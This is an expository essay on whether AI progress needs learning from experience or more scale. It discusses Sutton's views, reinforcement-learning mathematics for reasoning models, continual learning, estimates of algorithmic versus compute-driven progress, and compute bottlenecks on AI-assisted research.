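Richard Sutton thinks AI systems will have to learn the way a new employee does. The employee can't practise on a thousand scored copies of the job before starting it, so they have to try things, see what happens and keep learning. Sutton made this case in September 2025 in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview about why he considers language models a dead end. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the lab's aim as AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a brain.

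### Goals and feedback

Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Text shows what a person did in some situation, so a model trained on it can imitate the person, but it gets no feedback on whether its own actions are good. A chatbot's weights also don't change when a user's reply differs from what it would have predicted.

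Patel objected that a model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics. But he said that in mathematics a system only has to work out the consequences of known rules, while in the physical world it has to learn the consequences of its actions.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, is a former student of Sutton's. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose replacing imitation with systems that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of actions and observations, with rewards that come from the results. For a fitness assistant, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Someone who eats a cake provides better information than an expert who rates the recipe by reading it,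 because the expert can reward only what they already believe about cakes.

Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The example also shows that they are far from rejecting human data, since AlphaProof needed those first proofs to start.

### Is pretraining a good place to start?

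Sutton reconciles this view with "The Bitter Lesson" by treating language models as both a good and a bad example of it. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that they let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but only by absorbing human knowledge from the internet, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel replied that pretraining gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem. The model then gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents this, but said that starting from human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad" in practice, because researchers become attached to it.

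The history of Go supports both of them. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) points out that the original AlphaGo became superhuman even though it started from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which used none, was stronger still, though it also had a better network. Starting without human data is harder in language, because a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, and so would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

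By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like. He objects that the model stops learning when people begin to use it.

### How reasoning models learn

Reasoning models already learn partly from the results of their own attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical method. The model writes 16 solutions to the same mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution then gets an advantage:

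advantage = its score − the average score of the group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common, even though nobody has shown the model examples of them.

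If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time will fail all 16 attempts only 1% of the time, but a model that solves it 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Patel's reply, since pretraining has to raise the success rate far enough that reinforcement learning has some correct solutions to learn from.

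### How little a score teaches

In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, a solution could have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of final answer. All 14,336 tokens receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. At Chinchilla's loss, the same number of tokens of ordinary text contain about 40,000 bits that the model could not predict. Most of those bits are unpredictable for any model, because they reflect arbitrary choices of wording. But by DeepMind's formula, a perfect predictor would eliminate about 4,700 of them, so even the learnable part is thousands of times larger than the score.

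Experiments by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab support this estimate. In 2025 they froze a model's weights and trained only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. When the model learned from large sets of examples, small adapters lacked the capacity to store everything. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, even the smallest adapter worked as well as training the whole network, as one would expect if there was little information to store.

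A bit of information from a checker may still be more useful than a bit from text, because it shows whether the model's own solution works. The model may need only a few thousand such bits to learn when to use the knowledge it already contains.

A system would learn more from each attempt if it had a value function, a second set of predictions that continually estimates how well things will turn out in the end. Sutton's example is chess, where the only real reward is winning. When a player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and that increase immediately reinforces the capture. He applies the same idea to someone building a company over ten years, who can tell after a good month that success has become more likely.

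A model might start with a 25% chance of solving a problem. It finds a clever substitution, which raises the chance to 70%, then makes a sign error, which lowers it to 5%, and gives a wrong answer. With the final score alone, every token gets −0.25, including those in the substitution. With an accurate value function, the substitution gets +0.45, the sign error −0.65 and the rest −0.05. These still add up to −0.25, but the sign error now gets most of the blame.

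The value function learns its estimates by temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent. After each step it moves the old estimate V(s) part of the way towards the next one:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (V(s′) − V(s))

At the end of an attempt, the actual result replaces V(s′). If α is 0.1 and a position valued at 0.5 leads to one valued at 0.7, the first position's value rises to 0.52. The information still comes from final results, but the function combines results from many attempts and applies them to each step of a new one.

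Many developers leave value functions out of reasoning training and use the group average instead, because it is hard to estimate whether a half-finished argument will succeed. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), using networks to score intermediate steps gives more feedback than final scores alone, but requires more computing.

Sutton told Patel that a system should learn a model of the world from everything it senses after it acts, with reward as a small but crucial part. His position is therefore closer to LeCun's than his emphasis on reward suggests. It also partly supports the case for pretraining, since both approaches learn mostly from prediction, though pretraining uses other people's experience.

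### The shape of the curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. The loss in pretraining falls along a power law, but here the share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run gets 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

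The team used the curve to accurately forecast how a model with 8 billion parameters would perform after 100,000 GPU-hours of training, based on the first 50,000.

The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and recipe, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning slowed the early gains but also raised the ceiling. A larger model raised it too. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has many more in total, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. The two models also had different pretraining, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

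Other measurements show a straight line rather than an S-shaped curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, including on tasks the model hadn't trained on. But the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so a developer can't tell from a straight line how far away the ceiling is.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a line and an S-shaped curve to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to almost twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

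### Do larger starting models gain more?

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning.

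The lower a model's pretraining loss, the better it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest amount, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by performance, with a correlation of 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. At the same number of training tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster, so data affected the rate of improvement more than size did. Pretraining data had the same effect in mathematics for a model with a billion parameters.

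The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the compute used for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

Experiments with language models also suggest that size helps. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites tests of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which the larger ones learned more from each example. Size matters even without pretraining on text, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best network size for reinforcement learning grows as a power law with compute.

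So far, human data has helped systems that learn from rewards, and Hinton's combination of data and computation still works in this new kind of training. These experiments can't rule out Sutton's prediction that a system without human data will eventually do better, because none of them included a strong system of that kind.

### New abilities or old ones?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already put into a model, pretraining limits what the model can do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but with enough tries the same models without that training solved as many problems or more.

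A small example shows how both can happen. A pretrained model solves problem X half the time and problem Y 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises X to 90% but lowers Y to zero. The average success rate on one try rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 tries, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning will solve only X.

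Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on most of their mathematics tests, but not on a planning task called BoxNet, where training on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. On a set of 240 questions, the trained model used fewer methods per question than the original model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence of new methods, because a method the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

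In chess, Shen and colleagues could look at the probability the model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why success with 16 tries hardly improved in the larger models.

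The distinction matters less when a problem takes many steps. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the proof is in practice a new ability. A model that can complete such proofs can also receive rewards on problems it previously couldn't learn from, so the limit set by pretraining can move.

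### Learning after release

Reinforcement learning of this kind still ends before release. Sutton thinks this is a fundamental mistake because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any mind that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, including what a particular client likes or how one company does its accounts. The system will have to learn these things while it is in use.

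Developers have partial substitutes, the simplest of which is a long context. If an employee takes in 20,000 words a day, or about 26,000 tokens, a million-token context holds less than two months of work. A model can also write notes for itself and read them later, but it may leave out a detail that later turns out to be important.

These substitutes can work very well over short periods, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed when the software preserved the model's earlier play. A forum reply to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the general point that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't.

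Another option is to retrain the model. Javed gives the example of Cursor, whose programming assistant learns from the combined data of many users. He considers this real continual learning. But he thinks it is inefficient for a person who wants to teach the model something specific, because that person has to compete with 100,000 others.

Updating the weights after every new experience causes catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network with a single weight w predicts y as w times x, and has learned w = 3 from an example where x = 2 and y = 6. If it then trains only on an example where x = 1 and y = 1, w moves to 1, and its prediction for x = 2 falls from 6 to 2. A large network has room for both examples, but gradient descent on the new one alone doesn't preserve what the network learned from the old one. Large mixed batches reduce the problem because each update uses both old and new examples.

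The type of training also matters. Cheng and colleagues found that training Google's Gemma 3 to imitate another model's mathematical solutions made it worse on every test outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning lowered some scores too, but did less damage. One reason is that it adjusts answers the model already gives, while imitation makes the model's answers more like another model's.

In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used this difference in a method called self-distillation. A model with a demonstration in its context teaches a copy without the demonstration, and the copy trains on its own attempts. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones, though that is still far from years of learning in a job.

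Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when something new comes in. A network can also lose its ability to learn. When Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image tasks, its accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% to about 77% by the 2,000th task. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, prevented the decline by continually replacing a few little-used neurons with random new ones. Those networks were small. Javed says that Oak Lab's methods can't simply be added to an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a new one from the beginning.

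Personal weights would also be inefficient to run, for the same reason as Hinton's fast weights. Adapters make this more efficient because each user needs only a small set of extra weights.

Patel thinks the lack of continual learning severely limits what models can do in the economy. He argues that people are useful at work largely because they pick up context and improve with practice. In a 2025 essay, he compared current models to saxophone students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either, and no instructions would be good enough for that student to succeed.

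The saxophone comparison is unfair to models because they already know a lot about saxophones. In software, law or accounting, much of what a newcomer needs to know is already in files that a model can read in minutes. The inability to learn from experience is a more serious limit where experienced workers can't explain what they know, and where nobody else has had the same experience. In those jobs, a larger network would start with better general knowledge, but it would make the same mistake in its hundredth week as in its first unless something recorded the correction.

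## How much past progress came from scale and how much from new methods

Hinton's critics mostly argue about what AI will need next, but he claims that most past progress came from scale, which researchers can check against the networks people have already trained. Most of the measurements support him for the best models of each period. They also suggest that some of the most valuable ideas helped mainly in large networks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of new methods from the effect of scale.

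### Effective compute

Researchers compare better methods with more computing by measuring both in effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute, adopting it helps as much as using ten times the compute with the old method.

Suppose training compute grows a hundredfold while methods become ten times as efficient. Effective compute then grows a thousandfold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms:

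scale's share = log(100) / log(1,000) = 2/3

"Methods" covers everything except the amount of compute, so it usually includes better-chosen training text as well as better networks. The gain from a new method is measured by how much more compute the old method would need to match it. This measure fails for anything the old method couldn't do with any amount of compute, because the gain is then infinite.

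### The record from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and scores on standard collections of text. They took DeepMind's loss formula and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date:

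effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted rates imply that the compute needed to reach the same loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). From 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. The base-10 logarithms of those gains are about 4.34 and 6, so scale's share on this measure is 6/(6 + 4.34), or 58%.

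Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had improved the models' predictions, averaging over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to methods. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, more parameters accounted for 57% of the improvement, more data for 36% and better methods for only 7%. However, according to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Ho wouldn't rely much on the apparent decline in the contribution of methods after the transformer. He informally estimates that software accounts for about half of progress, because he includes improvements made after pretraining.

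The data are thin for such precise numbers. Newer models have both better methods and more compute, so their effects are hard to separate. When the team left out the transformers, the estimate became too noisy to show any progress in methods. The estimate also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that dropping this assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

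Retraining old image networks gives a cleaner comparison. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's 1989 digit network at its original size and cut its error rate by 60% using modern training techniques. This is further evidence that slow computers and small datasets weren't the only obstacles in the 1980s.

### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They trained small transformers and reversed one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a better way of encoding word positions. Most of these improvements had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate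 gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team didn't test, the total came to about 76, far below 22,000.

Larger runs explained much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one, while a transformer without the later improvements scaled about as well as one with them. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a factor of 352, Chinchilla's balance between model size and data gives another 3.7, and all the other changes together give about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of roughly 3,360 times. On the logarithmic measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of this gain, and the transformer and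 Chinchilla's rule together account for 88%.

Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with a factor of only 6.6 for a similar amount of compute. Their method hardly allowed the transformer's benefit to grow with scale, and it probably attributed some of that benefit to the passage of time.

The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930, and Tadepalli (2026) still uses that figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

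### Better networks or better text?

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text, on which they spend billions of dollars.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining network recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The combinations were trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the oldest text to the newest improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes was equivalent to using about 15 times the compute, again less than the product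 of the two separate gains.

This makes it harder to say what counts as scale. Hinton credited "data and computation", so if better text counts as data, considerably more of the progress supports his view. But most of the newer collections were selected from the same web pages, and deciding what to discard takes ingenuity. Hinton's claim is more plausible if "data" means the amount of text, in which case this gain counts as coming from methods.

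The result may not hold for the largest models either. Small networks have little capacity, so bad text harms their performance more. Patel and Han also think new network designs mattered mainly because they let developers use more compute. A change that keeps a training run on thousands of chips from failing may do nothing for a small model.

### Recent models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for Hinton's view in the period after ChatGPT appeared. It relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to their compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent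 to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

That growth figure is probably too high. The top model at the start of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The top model at the end was GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI hasn't published. With a 7.5-fold gain from methods, scale would account for 70% of the progress if compute had grown a hundredfold, and 53% if it had grown tenfold.

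Methods matter far more when a developer wants to match an existing model with less compute or money. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance by about a factor of three each year.

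But some of the progress credited to new methods depends on the scale of other models. When a small model learns from a large one by distillation, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. They then credit the gain to methods, although someone had to train the large model first.

The next table converts several estimates into a common form. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s rate for the most compute-intensive models. For example, if methods become ten times as efficient each year, scale's share of progress is log(5)/log(50), or 41%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* covers only the core learning algorithms, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls.

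| Source | What counts as methods | Yearly gain | Scale's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | core learning algorithms since 2018 | about 1.3× | 86% |
| Patel and Han | networks and text, small models | 1.57× | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | network and training changes, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | all pretraining improvements | 2.7× | 62% |
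| Epoch AI | all training improvements, best guess | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | 28–37% |

The high estimates need the most caution. Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly efficiency gain runs from 2 to 50 times. Epoch points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with their similar designs. A reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that MIRI's result depends on a few unusually inefficient large models, such as Grok 3, which make almost any later model look efficient by comparison.

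Tadepalli measures practical progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. He attributes 46% of the recent growth in that length to software, with a range of 31 to 71%, and the rest to compute. So for recent progress, a roughly even split between scale and new methods is about as plausible as scale accounting for a clear majority.

### Gains that belong to both

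Better data can't completely settle the division between scale and methods, because a method's value can depend on scale. A new design might be as useful as a tenfold increase in compute in a small network, but as useful as a hundredfold increase in a network trained with a thousand times the compute. If a developer adopted the design and scaled up a thousandfold, the old design would need 100,000 times the original compute to match the result.

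If the developer adopts the design first, the design contributes one order of magnitude and scaling up contributes four. If the developer scales up first, scaling contributes three and the design contributes two. Scale's share is therefore 80% or 60% depending on the order, and both figures are correct. Averaging over the possible orderings, as Ho and colleagues did, gives 70%, but averaging is a convention for dividing the credit and doesn't show how much each change really contributed.

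The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger modern transformers that all use the same design. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over slightly simpler transformers stays at a factor of two. Researchers who use LSTMs as the baseline could therefore measure rapid progress in methods even if nobody had a new idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing.

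Hinton's claim holds in a weaker form. Growth in computing probably contributed more than any other single factor to the best language models up to 2023, and most new ideas added little by comparison. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who spent a 2023 budget on LSTMs would have matched only an early transformer trained with about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/8,000 of what GPT-3 used. Hinton's remark that transformers had to come along to make it all efficient fits this estimate better than his general ranking of scale above ideas.

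One change of design apparently contributed more than all the small refinements together, which gives some support to critics who expect progress to need another idea as important as the transformer. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such changes are still possible. Its 7.4-billion-parameter model, which uses a technique called model growth, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests with about a twentieth of the compute, and its advantage increased with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, though, so some of that saving may come from other improvements since then.

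Finding such changes may take a lot of compute, which supports Patel's reply to Sutskever about small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at a larger one.

Reasoning models are better evidence for the critics. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score since September 2024 has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The new training method evidently made a large difference, but it also used more computing, so here too both scale and method contributed.

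### How large the networks became

Compute and model size grew together for several years, then stopped growing together. OpenAI disclosed the sizes of its models until GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In April 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

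Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the sizes of later models from their speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o was therefore probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Source of the figure |
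|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | disclosed |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397 billion | disclosed |

Erdil attributes the shrinkage mainly to ChatGPT's popularity, which made the cost of running models matter more. Developers responded by training smaller networks for longer. Meta kept its main model at 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but raised the training text from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. Distillation also helped small models, and reasoning models write so many tokens that each token has to be cheap. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU had 540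 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

Many developers also adopted the mixture of experts, which makes "size" ambiguous. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, though all of them have to be in memory.

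Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. The largest Llama 3 model, whose 405 billion parameters are all active, took more than ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still rates DeepSeek-V3 as the better model, and attributes this partly to its more efficient attention and its training to predict several tokens at once.

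### GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far, without giving a size. Many users were disappointed, because it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per token of output and didn't seem good enough to justify the price. In OpenAI's tests, it answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On competition mathematics, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%.

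The larger network was better than its predecessor at both, but OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to improve at mathematics. Within weeks the company announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. A comment on *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that the model may still have been useful inside OpenAI for helping to train GPT-5, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

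OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check Erdil's forecast, which gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. The consultancy Omdia estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026), but such an estimate has to rely on guesses for closed models.

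*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to infer the sizes of models from how many obscure facts they know. A model has to store the year a small museum opened, because it can't work out the year as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. Recording which of 500 possible years it was takes about 9 bits, and experiments suggest that a network stores 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Li put 1,400 questions to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in their scores. Estimates for closed models could be off by about a factor of three either way, but several of these models are plausibly larger than the largest open one.

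On the same test, newer open models knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, compared with 41% for active parameters. Parameter count therefore still tracks how much a model knows, but it has become a poor guide to how well a model reasons, unless the models compared come from the same period and had similar training. Compute is a better guide if it includes reinforcement learning and the computing spent on each answer. Pretraining compute explains only about a third of the differences in score across all 809 models, by Mertens and colleagues' figures.

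## Whether AI systems can supply the missing ideas

If progress needs another idea as important as the transformer, AI systems may be able to find it. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them. If they could also find a better learning method, or a way for models to keep learning after release, progress might not slow much even if Sutskever and Sutton are right about what networks lack. A developer would build the largest network it could and use it to search for the missing ideas, and the dispute about size would mostly concern how past progress happened.

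The usual reply is that ideas about neural networks are easy to come up with, but testing them takes a lot of computing power. Alex Paino's warning about ideas that fail at larger scale would also apply to ideas from AI systems, and a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to the view that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more hardware.

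### Researchers and chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It then gets AI researchers that can do the work of 100,000 people, but no more chips. If every advance takes one experiment and all the ideas are equally promising, progress continues at the old rate, because the laboratory can still test only 100 ideas a month. Progress could speed up enormously if the AI researchers can predict which experiments will fail, or learn as much from smaller ones.

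Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and computing both start at 1 and count equally, research output is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing. The table shows the output when labour grows a thousandfold and computing stays the same.

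| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories, using data on research computing and wages. In the baseline model, labour and computing were strong substitutes. A second model allowed for the growth of the largest training runs, and in that model σ was close to zero. If a laboratory has a hundred times as much computing for research, but the models it wants to improve also take a hundred times as much to train, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu admit that the data were thin, but the contrast between the two results shows that the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large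 ones.

Past results are mixed on whether small tests can identify the designs that work best at scale. The ranking of Yi Tay's ten architectures changed as they grew. But in the MIT team's small runs, the transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM, so a small test would have identified the most valuable design change of the period, though it would have greatly underestimated the benefit.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computing for experiments and computing for running the AI researchers as separate bottlenecks. If a developer went from a few thousand researchers to a few million without adding chips, each would have about a thousandth as much computing for experiments, and even less once some of the chips were used to run the AI researchers.

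Tadepalli models a different limit, which arises when research consists of tasks that can't easily replace one another. If finding the right idea takes one day in ten and only people can do it, making everything else instant speeds up research at most tenfold. Running more copies of the same model doesn't raise that limit, but a more capable model could, by doing some of the work of finding ideas.

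### Tests on unpublished research

Most tests of AI systems as researchers give the systems a number to improve, and the systems do well. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial in which people had to make a training script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But someone had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Two other teams tested models on that earlier part of research, using work that the models couldn't have seen.

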